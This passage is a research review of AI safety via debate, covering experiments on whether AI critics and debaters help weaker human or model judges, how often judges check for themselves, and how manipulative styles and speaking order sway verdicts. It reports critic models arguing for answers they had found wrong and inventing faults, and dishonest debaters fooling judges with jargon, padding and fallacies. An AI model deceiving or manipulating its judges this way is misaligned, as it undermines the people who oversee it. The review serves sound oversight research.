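The AI review that labelled some correct rejections "lucky" also recorded whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing a program or working out a puzzle's rule from the examples. The rates below are for correct verdicts only.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
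| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that gained from debate nearly always did their own checking. The other two did so most of the time without a critic, but much less often with one. Instead, they tended to restate what the debaters had said or to accept an answer because both debaters agreed on it.

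Checking an answer using the proposer's own reasoning often isn't enough. In at least 89% of the false acceptances on puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the answer followed it. In false rejections, the judges usually did plenty of work but got it wrong, for instance by deriving a slightly mistaken rule.

The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they can't show whether checking made a verdict more likely to be correct. Each rate for the code judges comes from between 51 and 89 verdicts, and no human verified the AI reviewer's labels. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% to 31%, too far to be noise, but this judge's macro-F1 was almost the same in both formats. Either its checks had done little to improve its verdicts, or information from the critic made up for the reduced checking.

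### Two debates up close

In one contest problem, a program is given two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when every node except the root is attached directly to it. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n* but let through those from *n* to 2*n* − 2. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree with subtree sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.

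When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the debate it rejected the program with 0.95 confidence. The full transcript shows that the critic had officially agreed with the proposer, although Elasky and colleagues present the case as a critic supplying an objection and a judge confirming it. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out the correct minimum and noticed that the program would fail on an input of 2 and 2. It then reasoned that it had been instructed to stand by its position, and argued that the program was correct. Its reasoning seems to have stayed in the transcript, because the proposer dismissed worries about such inputs in its reply. The judge returned to the point the critic had abandoned, tried 3 and 3, which neither debater had tested, and ruled that both debaters were wrong.

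The judge checked for itself here and did better than the critic, though it needed the critic to suggest where to look. The same thing happened in the researchers' example of a successful puzzle debate. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of its answer, decided that this might be fine, and agreed with the proposer. The judge compared the answer with the five training examples, found that each contained the input grid only once, and rejected the answer.

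The researchers' example of a judge who failed to check comes from a debate about a contest program that supposedly prints 4 for an input of zero. The full transcript contradicts their account of this debate too. The program has a line for zero and correctly prints 1, so the judge's table was right on that point. The critic invented the fault by claiming that the program multiplies its input by four.

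The program is wrong for a different reason. The problem asks for the fewest grid points someone must block to seal off a circle of radius *n*. For a radius of 4 the program prints 16, but the right number is 20. Neither debater noticed this. The proposer said that for any radius above zero the answer was four times the smallest power of two that is at least *n*, and in its last speech the critic accepted this formula as proved. The judge then used the formula to decide what the program should print. The formula gives the right results for the three samples in the problem. The judge tried only one larger radius, 10, and wrote that the program's output of 64 was correct, when the right number is 56.

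This judge checked the critic's objection against the code and rightly dismissed it, but it mistakenly accepted the proposer's formula without checking it. The program was wrong, as the critic claimed, but the fault the critic described was invented. A judge that believed the critic would therefore have scored better than this one did by checking the objection.

### Does the judge check or copy?

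Several results suggest that the judges gained from debate mainly by following a better critic. In the three pairings where the judge gained, its score with a critic was within about 3 points of the critic's own score. A judge that added much checking of its own should have scored clearly higher than the critic.

Elasky and colleagues also gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the debaters' model. It scored 0.80 from the answer alone, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. After full debates, the two judges scored about the same, at 0.84 and 0.83. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This supports the condition that the critic must be a better classifier than the judge, since the critic now had little to add. But if the original judge had relied heavily on its own checking, replacing it with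 a stronger model should have improved the verdicts after debates as well.

Critics who are wrong also mislead these judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), compares judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they get right, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-20B and from 0.78 to 0.52 for Qwen3-4B. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, so copying the critic doesn't explain the whole drop. Even so, the post concludes that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the prompts told them to check for themselves.

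This is hard to reconcile with Qwen3.5-35B's checking rate of 98%. Part of the explanation may be that the rate excludes wrong verdicts. A judge can also appear to check while only following the critic's reasoning step by step, as the puzzle judges did with the proposer's reasoning.

The five pairings can't show whether checking is necessary, because the two conditions, a much better critic and a judge that checks, always held or failed together. Giving gpt-oss-20B a far stronger critic would test this directly. If its verdicts improved while it went on summarising rather than checking, copying the critic would be enough. Copying would still be a poor basis for supervision, because a judge that copies is only as reliable as the critic, and training a critic to win does little to keep it reliable.

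The rewritten post reports results for three pairings on competition mathematics and counts two of them as gains, but the results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer. Qwen3-4B did worse after debate (0.58) than with the answer alone (0.63). Only Qwen3.5-35B did better after debate (0.69) than with the answer alone (0.64). In mathematics, the proposer's speeches made all three judges worse, and much of the critic's effect was to undo that damage.

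### Removing the rebuttals

In the pairings that gained, the speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. The judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 99.2% of cases for Gemini, 94.1% for Opus and 96.3% for Qwen. On the puzzles, leaving them out also cut the estimated cost per task from $1.55 to $0.76 for the Opus models and from $0.49 to $0.13 for the Gemini models.

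The rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, which switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it in 104 cases and from accepting to rejecting in 28. This helped the proposer but hardly changed the judge's error rate, because the judge accepted both correct and wrong answers more often.

This fits poorly with the theoretical case for debate, in which the exchange narrows a dispute step by step until the judge can settle it. These debates narrowed little because the critic had already given its reasons and the later speeches mostly repeated them, as when the puzzle critic kept insisting on a 7 that wasn't in the grid. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to models not trained to debate, and extra rounds may matter more once training rewards debaters for using them well.

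### Objections from readers

A commenter on the post, whom the researchers call Julian, objected that macro-F1 could make debate look better than it was. The score depends on how many answers are correct and how often the judge accepts. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Judges accept more often after consultancy than after debate, so debate might score higher only because it makes their verdicts more balanced.

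Elasky and colleagues agreed this was a weakness and tested it. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge accepting answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about 1 point apart, but the actual difference was 14 points. Youden's *J*, which is 0 for any random judge, also rose significantly in every pairing they count as a gain. Plain accuracy rose by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen on code. These results answer the objection for the three original gains.

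Julian's other objection was that a critic who may agree isn't really an adversary, and that the setup looked more like a grader with extra help. Julian thought research on supervising untrusted AI needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted the description. Elasky and Nakasako had explained in a February 2026 post that they let participants choose their positions because they didn't want to train models to deliberately argue for wrong answers. They plan to train debaters under both kinds of rules. In their version, debaters who disagree compete for the reward, while debaters who agree get nothing if they are right and both lose if they are wrong.

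Julian seems right that the experiment can show whether a second opinion from a mostly sincere model improves a weaker model's verdicts, which is useful to anyone labelling answers today. The experiment gives little evidence about which side would gain if the critic were trying to deceive the judge.

Another commenter pointed out that the judge and the debaters always came from the same family of models, so they might understand each other unusually well or share blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned to test judges from other families.

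### When a check makes the verdict worse

A small experiment in 2026 found that giving a judge more ways to check can hurt, although it should help if checking is what matters. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, one assigned the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent, but the judge didn't. After reading the debate, the judge could ask another copy of the model, which had the description, whether the text supported a particular statement. This checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

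The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With one question, the larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 28 debates instead of 6. The smaller judge's increase with one question could be due to chance, but its results were also worst with two questions.

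In about 60% of the cases where the larger judge went from right to wrong, it had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker said it was false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text says that the government paid and doesn't mention any dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which undermined the honest debater's case.

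The smaller judge more often made a mistake of its own, which accounts for about 80% of its switches from right to wrong. It picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got it confirmed, and decided that this debater had the better case. For instance, a judge deciding whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy might confirm that the country had to develop a new industry quickly, which could be true whether the economy ended up stronger or weaker.

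The larger judge was already right in 98% of debates, so a perfect checker could have raised that by at most 2 points, while each wrong answer from the checker could make it misjudge a debate it would otherwise have judged correctly. A more careful checker may largely eliminate those wrong answers. The other kind of failure is more worrying, because the checker worked properly and the judge asked it the wrong question. A dishonest debater can encourage such questions by filling its speeches with true statements that don't bear on the answer.

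Judges who do their own checking can go wrong too. In one of Elasky's code debates, both debaters correctly said that a program worked. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, said that the program would overwrite the last item of a list when an index reached −1, although the line just above prevents this. It then gave two different accounts of what the program would print, both wrong, and rejected it. The researchers suspected that their instructions to find an independent counterexample had encouraged the judge to invent faults, so they tried the simpler prompt. With the gpt-oss judge, however, the simpler prompt lowered the debate score from 0.79 to 0.73, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required form. The best wording for the instructions can therefore depend on the model.

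## Whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate

More skilled debaters might help even a judge who checks poorly reach more accurate verdicts, but only if skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. Skill helps an honest debater find evidence that a weaker one would miss, but it also helps a dishonest debater choose misleading evidence and hide the weak points of a false story.

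The early experiments tested this by assigning each debater an answer to defend. Most used questions from QuALITY, a reading test based largely on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judge chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

### Arguments that didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who could open the whole story for only 90 seconds.

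Judges who had only the story were right on between 62.5% and 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised the range to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further, and judges were right on between 67.7% and 71.7% of questions.

Judges were slightly more likely to pick the answer with the longer argument, although arguments for right answers weren't longer than the others. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading. The writers hadn't seen each other's work, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. Parrish and colleagues thought a second turn might fix this.

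Reading arguments and counter-arguments did not make judges more accurate in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Writers added a counter-argument to each argument, and 16 judges who had done well in a pilot had five minutes per judgement. Without any arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% when they had arguments and counter-arguments. They abstained on the rest. The difference between the two conditions could be due to chance. The researchers then changed the pay so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

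In a sample the researchers rated, the arguments for right answers scored higher than those for wrong ones. The judges were therefore usually reading a stronger case for the right answer, so poor writing doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help them. But both experiments were hard tests, because the judges in the comparison group already had the quotations and the debate could help only through the arguing itself. Later studies mostly used easier comparisons.

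### Skilled people and early models

Michael and colleagues got the first positive result. Their judges couldn't see the story, and in 91% of debates they started out giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. The judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of the 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

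The debaters were more skilled than the freelance writers had been, and judges could question them and ask for more rounds. But the researchers also compared debate with consultancy, which is an easier baseline to beat than a judge who has both sides' quotations, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

Judges got about 25 of the debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater did not use important evidence. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, in 29% the dishonest debater exploited the judge's mistaken intuition, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. These categories overlap. The researchers expect better debaters to omit important evidence less often. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the dishonest debaters in the study may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily.

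The experiment also used GPT-4 as debater and consultant. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. With more skilled people in those roles, accuracy was 6 points higher in debate and 6 points lower in consultancy. Optimists about debate predict this pattern, but neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from the human one. Much of the difference in consultancy came from GPT-4 being a bad liar. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and dishonest GPT-4 consultants only 13%. As a debater, GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate.

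Accuracy also doesn't show how often judges were too confident. Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who immediately answered 50% and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, which used GPT-4 or a human consultant. In those three, judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% without listening.

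At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of the model Claude 2 to debate the same kind of question. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, earlier models had trouble engaging with their opponents, so each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's. Training rewarded each debater for making the judge favour its answer more. The judge's accuracy didn't clearly rise as the debaters became more persuasive.

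Training the judge on questions with known answers worked better, raising its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. The accuracy of a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so an AI judge could answer many of these questions without the story or a debate. Accuracy fell considerably when the debaters differed in strength, which suggests that being right was too small an advantage to make up for weaker arguing. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show a benefit from stronger debaters.

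### Picking the most persuasive argument

The clearest evidence that stronger debaters make judges more accurate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers again used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. Debaters wrote three rounds of arguments, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. To make a debater stronger, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. That model couldn't see the story either.

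The table shows accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo debating and choosing the best of 16 arguments.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

For the AI judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without help and judging with the full story.

Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for arguing the right answer and for arguing the wrong one. If *A* is the first rating minus the second, the chance that the judge picks the right answer when a debater faces its own copy is

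1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))

A rating advantage *A* of 100 points gives the judge 64% accuracy, and 200 points gives 76%. *A* grew as debaters became stronger overall, which means the honest rating rose more than the dishonest one. Judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters when copies of the same debater argued over new questions. In consultancy, optimisation made dishonest consultants more persuasive relative to honest ones, and judges became less accurate.

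Some of the truth's advantage may come from the models' reluctance to lie. Developers train them to be honest, and the researchers found that debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded. They reduced these concessions by rewriting the instructions and choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend, but they don't know how debate would work with models that are willing to deceive. The researchers who ran the next training experiment pointed out that the trend was also less clear among the strongest debaters.

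The 12-point gap between human and AI judges had several causes. The AI judge was overconfident and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, and its verdicts depended partly on the length and position of the arguments. The human judges were, if anything, underconfident. Their verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. But these judges had been selected and had practised for weeks. When they were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations.

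Khan and colleagues also tried to improve the AI judge. Taking the majority of several verdicts removed about a fifth of its errors, and showing it four sample debates with the right answers raised accuracy by about 6 points. Training a weaker judge to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse. Human and AI judges still differ with newer models. Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments.

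### When nothing is hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extended beyond stories hidden from the judge, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters did. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

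When judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Judges did even better when they could read the article.

Debate had little effect on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Results on image questions were also inconclusive. The researchers suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to weigh a debate. Later models have done better in some cases. Elasky and colleagues, for example, found gains with judges who saw the whole problem.

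Debater strength affected judges' accuracy less than in Khan's experiment. When the article was hidden from judges, they became slightly more accurate as debaters got stronger. When nothing was hidden, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and judges' accuracy changed little. Every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. Letting debaters choose the best of four arguments made them more persuasive but didn't measurably improve judges' accuracy.

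Kenton and colleagues found that when a single consultant chose which answer to argue for, judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges caught more wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate with open debate than with a consultant, and they were less accurate on tasks where they couldn't see the article.

Whether this counts against debate depends on how often the first debater is wrong. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 questions. A judge who agrees with a consultant 95% of the time, whatever the answer, is right on 86 questions. A judge who hears a debate and accepts 85% of right answers and half of the wrong ones is right on only 81 or 82. But the first judge's Youden's *J* is 0 and the second's is 0.35, so only the second judge is worth training on, despite being less accurate.

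### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) returned to the hidden stories and trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then debated itself, writing two versions of each speech. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each version, recorded the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side, and trained the model towards the version that did better. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to make its stated confidence more realistic.

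As the debater trained, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Nobody told the debater which answers were right, and the judge didn't change, so the gain came from the debater learning to win. Radhakrishnan had looked for this result and not found it. Training a consultant the same way made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

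By the end of training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also tended to do well with an ordinary GPT-4o that they hadn't trained with (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultant learned partly to exploit one particular judge.

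In the 2026 experiments on competition mathematics, training the critic made the weaker judge's verdicts worse, which limits what we can conclude from Arnesen's results. Arnesen's debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither had the last word, and one of them always had the right answer. The mathematics judges could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal. Training debaters to win can therefore make a judge more or less accurate, depending on the rules and the task.

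### Evidence and rebuttal

A debater who can quote from a story the judge can't see can help the judge without refuting anything. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, and the debater quotes a genuine passage that is four times as likely to appear in the story if the debater's answer is right. The judge should then put the probability that the answer is right at 80%. If the opponent replies that the passage is out of context, the judge learns little, because a debater could say this whichever answer was right. The reply matters if it comes with another passage that supplies the context, but then much of what the judge learns comes from the new passage.

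Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy. The accuracies are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's speeches | 68% |
| Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides' speeches together, with neither side replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply | 77% |

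Of the 9 points between the first row and the last, 7 come from hearing both sides and comparing them. The replies add at most the other 2, and some of that may come from the debaters being trained differently from the consultants. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates.

In experiments by Parrish and colleagues, quotations helped judges but arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues' AI judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and did worst with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Extra rounds of debate didn't help their AI judges either.

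Judges' accuracy doesn't depend only on how much evidence they see. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), yet judges were less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent would have a reason to quote.

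An opponent can also make a claim more believable by failing to answer it. One question in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues was what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but the other side could quote any passage that did mention them, so its failure to do so is evidence. The judge gets this evidence only if there is an opponent who knows the story and wants to win.

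Hidden-text experiments are a fair test of whether two rival debaters will bring out facts that the judge lacks. They are weaker evidence about the case that most concerned Irving and colleagues in 2018, where a judge may have all the facts but be unable to see what follows from them. Quoting a proof doesn't help a judge who can already read every line but can't tell whether one line follows from another. This is probably why the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study gained so little when nothing was hidden.

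Even when debate only has to supply facts the judge is missing, the judge needs a way to check them. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulations or experimental data in place of quotations. It is an open question whether this would work when the evidence is spread across a scientific literature rather than contained in a single story.

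### Measuring the payoff to honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of debate. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the right one for over 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions. A judge who believed everything it said would be over 90% accurate while providing no supervision. If the purpose of debate is to train honest models, researchers could instead measure directly how much a model gains by telling the truth.

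They run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The payoff to honesty is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

where each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model is arguing for. If the judge gives a truthful model 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the payoff is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the payoff is 0.

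In their experiment, they used a version without logarithms, equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the debaters. The last column restates this result as a difference in percentage points.

| Format | Payoff to honesty | Extra belief won by telling the truth |
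|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 points |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 points |

When the judge decides alone, the model's reward depends on whether it agrees with what the judge already believes, so this row shows how well the judge could do without help. Debate scores 6 to 9 points higher than this baseline. Its lead over consultancy is far larger, mostly because consultancy did badly.

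Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that judges are easier to manipulate when they can question a consultant. This is uncertain because they told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, but didn't include this in the instructions for the other formats. The whole method also relies on models lying competently when told to.

They also report that more capable debaters gained more from being honest, as Khan's results would suggest. But they calculated both capability and this gain from the same two probabilities, so in debate capability and gain would tend to rise together anyway. The result also comes from only one small judge and five debater set-ups, so it adds little to the earlier evidence.

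### Across larger gaps in ability

People may eventually have to judge debates between systems far more capable than they are, but most experiments cover only a few combinations of judge and debater. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) paired 13 models as judges and debaters, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and gave each model separate ratings for judging and debating. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the questions came from four collections, including QuALITY, with 20 from each.

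More capable models were better judges on three of the four collections, but debaters' ratings hardly changed with ability. Debaters in this set-up "win" when the judge picks the wrong answer, so the flat ratings mean that stronger debaters made the judge neither more nor less accurate. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because more persuasive debaters didn't overwhelm the judge. But the result is less hopeful than Khan's, because better arguing didn't help the judge find the right answer either. With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

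They used these trends to estimate how often supervision would succeed if the debaters were 400 rating points above the judge, allowing for a chain of intermediate models in which each supervises a stronger one. Their estimate for debate was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Their estimates for three other supervision games were between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a coin toss would almost never succeed in those games. The 400-point gap is also well outside their data, in which only 274 points separated the weakest model from the strongest.

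## Whether speaking order and style sway judges

Judges may also respond to things unrelated to the evidence, such as who spoke first or who sounded more like an expert. These effects could easily be mistaken for an advantage of attacking. If judges favour the last speaker and the critic always speaks last, the critic will win too often, but so would anyone else who spoke last. To separate these effects from an advantage of attacking, experimenters have to change the order or style of a debate while keeping the evidence the same.

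### Manipulated arguments about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit. The other accused the innocent person whom readers on a puzzle website had been most inclined to suspect. Each debater spoke three times, first presenting facts, then making the accusation and finally replying to the other side. The instructions barred them from inventing facts and from adding new evidence in their final replies.

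The judges were 369 people recruited online. Each read one debate without seeing the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they sided with the debater who accused the real culprit.

For each of four stories, the researchers generated an ordinary debate and then had the model rewrite one side's accusation and reply in each of four manipulative styles. They made two versions of each style for the true side and two for the false side, which gave 68 debates including the four ordinary ones. The table shows how many percentage points each style moved verdicts towards the side using it.

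| Style | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts from its opening speech | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Relied on one kind of faulty reasoning throughout | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and detail than it needed | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

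Together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 72 to 76 people judged each style, and no single style had a statistically significant effect. The wordy version also included an extra supporting reason, so length alone may not explain its effect.

People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulative style and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half of that difference. In ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so first speakers gained no votes when they were manipulative, while second speakers did. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this pattern may be partly chance, but it suggests that manipulation doesn't help every debater equally.

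The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulating side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest. The result shows how people respond to manipulations that have already worked on at least one AI judge, which may be stronger than ordinary jargon or padding. This selection resembles debate training, where a debater rewarded for winning also keeps whatever works on its judge.

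A bigger problem is that the researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the ordinary debate. Those speeches replied to the original accusation, so they couldn't point out a fallacy that was added later. Debate is supposed to protect judges by giving someone a reason to expose such tricks, and this experiment left that protection out. It therefore doesn't show, as Liu and colleagues claim, that presentation can sway people even when the other side can respond.

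Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly said which side had used the manipulative style. They had sided with the manipulator 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better than the others at finding the culprit. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or they may simply have thought that the side they had rejected was the biased one.

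### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

This counts against a simple last-mover advantage. The second speaker had the last word at every stage, so if that were enough to win, the true side should have done better when it spoke second. One possible explanation is that the first speaker introduced the case to judges who knew nothing about it, which shaped how they understood everything that followed.

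But these debaters had been told not to bring in new evidence at the end, which removed much of the advantage of speaking last. A critic in the 2026 mathematics experiments, by contrast, could save its attack for the final turn. The result therefore doesn't show that speaking last is harmless when a debater can use the final turn to raise a new objection.

The apparent effect of speaking order may instead come from differences between the stories, because each story had a fixed order. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in two others. The table shows accuracy for the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and the AI judges' results on the ordinary debates.

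| Story | Who spoke first | People who were right | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True side | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True side | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False side | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False side | 29% | 3 of 6 |

Liu and colleagues report that chance would produce an order effect this large less than once in a thousand times. Their calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they come from only four stories. If order made no difference and the stories varied in difficulty, there would still be a one in six chance that the true side spoke first in the two easiest stories.

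Differences between the stories' clues could explain the gap. In the necklace story, the culprit wore shoes with pointed heels, which leave marks in a thick carpet. People who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Many of the others suspected a colonel because of his large coat pockets. In the two stories where the false side spoke first, only three people relied mainly on physical evidence.

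The AI judges didn't share people's apparent preference for the first speaker. On the ordinary debates, 5 of their 12 verdicts were correct when the true side spoke first, and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Perhaps order affects people more than models, or perhaps people and models find different stories hard. Running each story in both orders would help settle this.

People identified the culprit in only about 52% of all debates, and in 37 of the 72 verdicts on debates without manipulation. The true side had no clear advantage even in these, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen an innocent suspect who looked guilty.

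Other experiments have found an advantage for the second speaker. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that the second debater has an advantage when the sides take turns. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player also did better when moving second, because it could choose its next pixel after seeing the liar's. Going second probably helps most when a debater can use what it has just learned. A judge who depends on the first speaker to explain the case may instead favour that speaker.

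### When the speakers vote

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found a first-speaker advantage in a different kind of debate. One stronger AI model and two copies of a weaker one discussed 798 multiple-choice questions, speaking in turn for four rounds. They tested each of ten model pairings both with the stronger model speaking first and with it speaking last.

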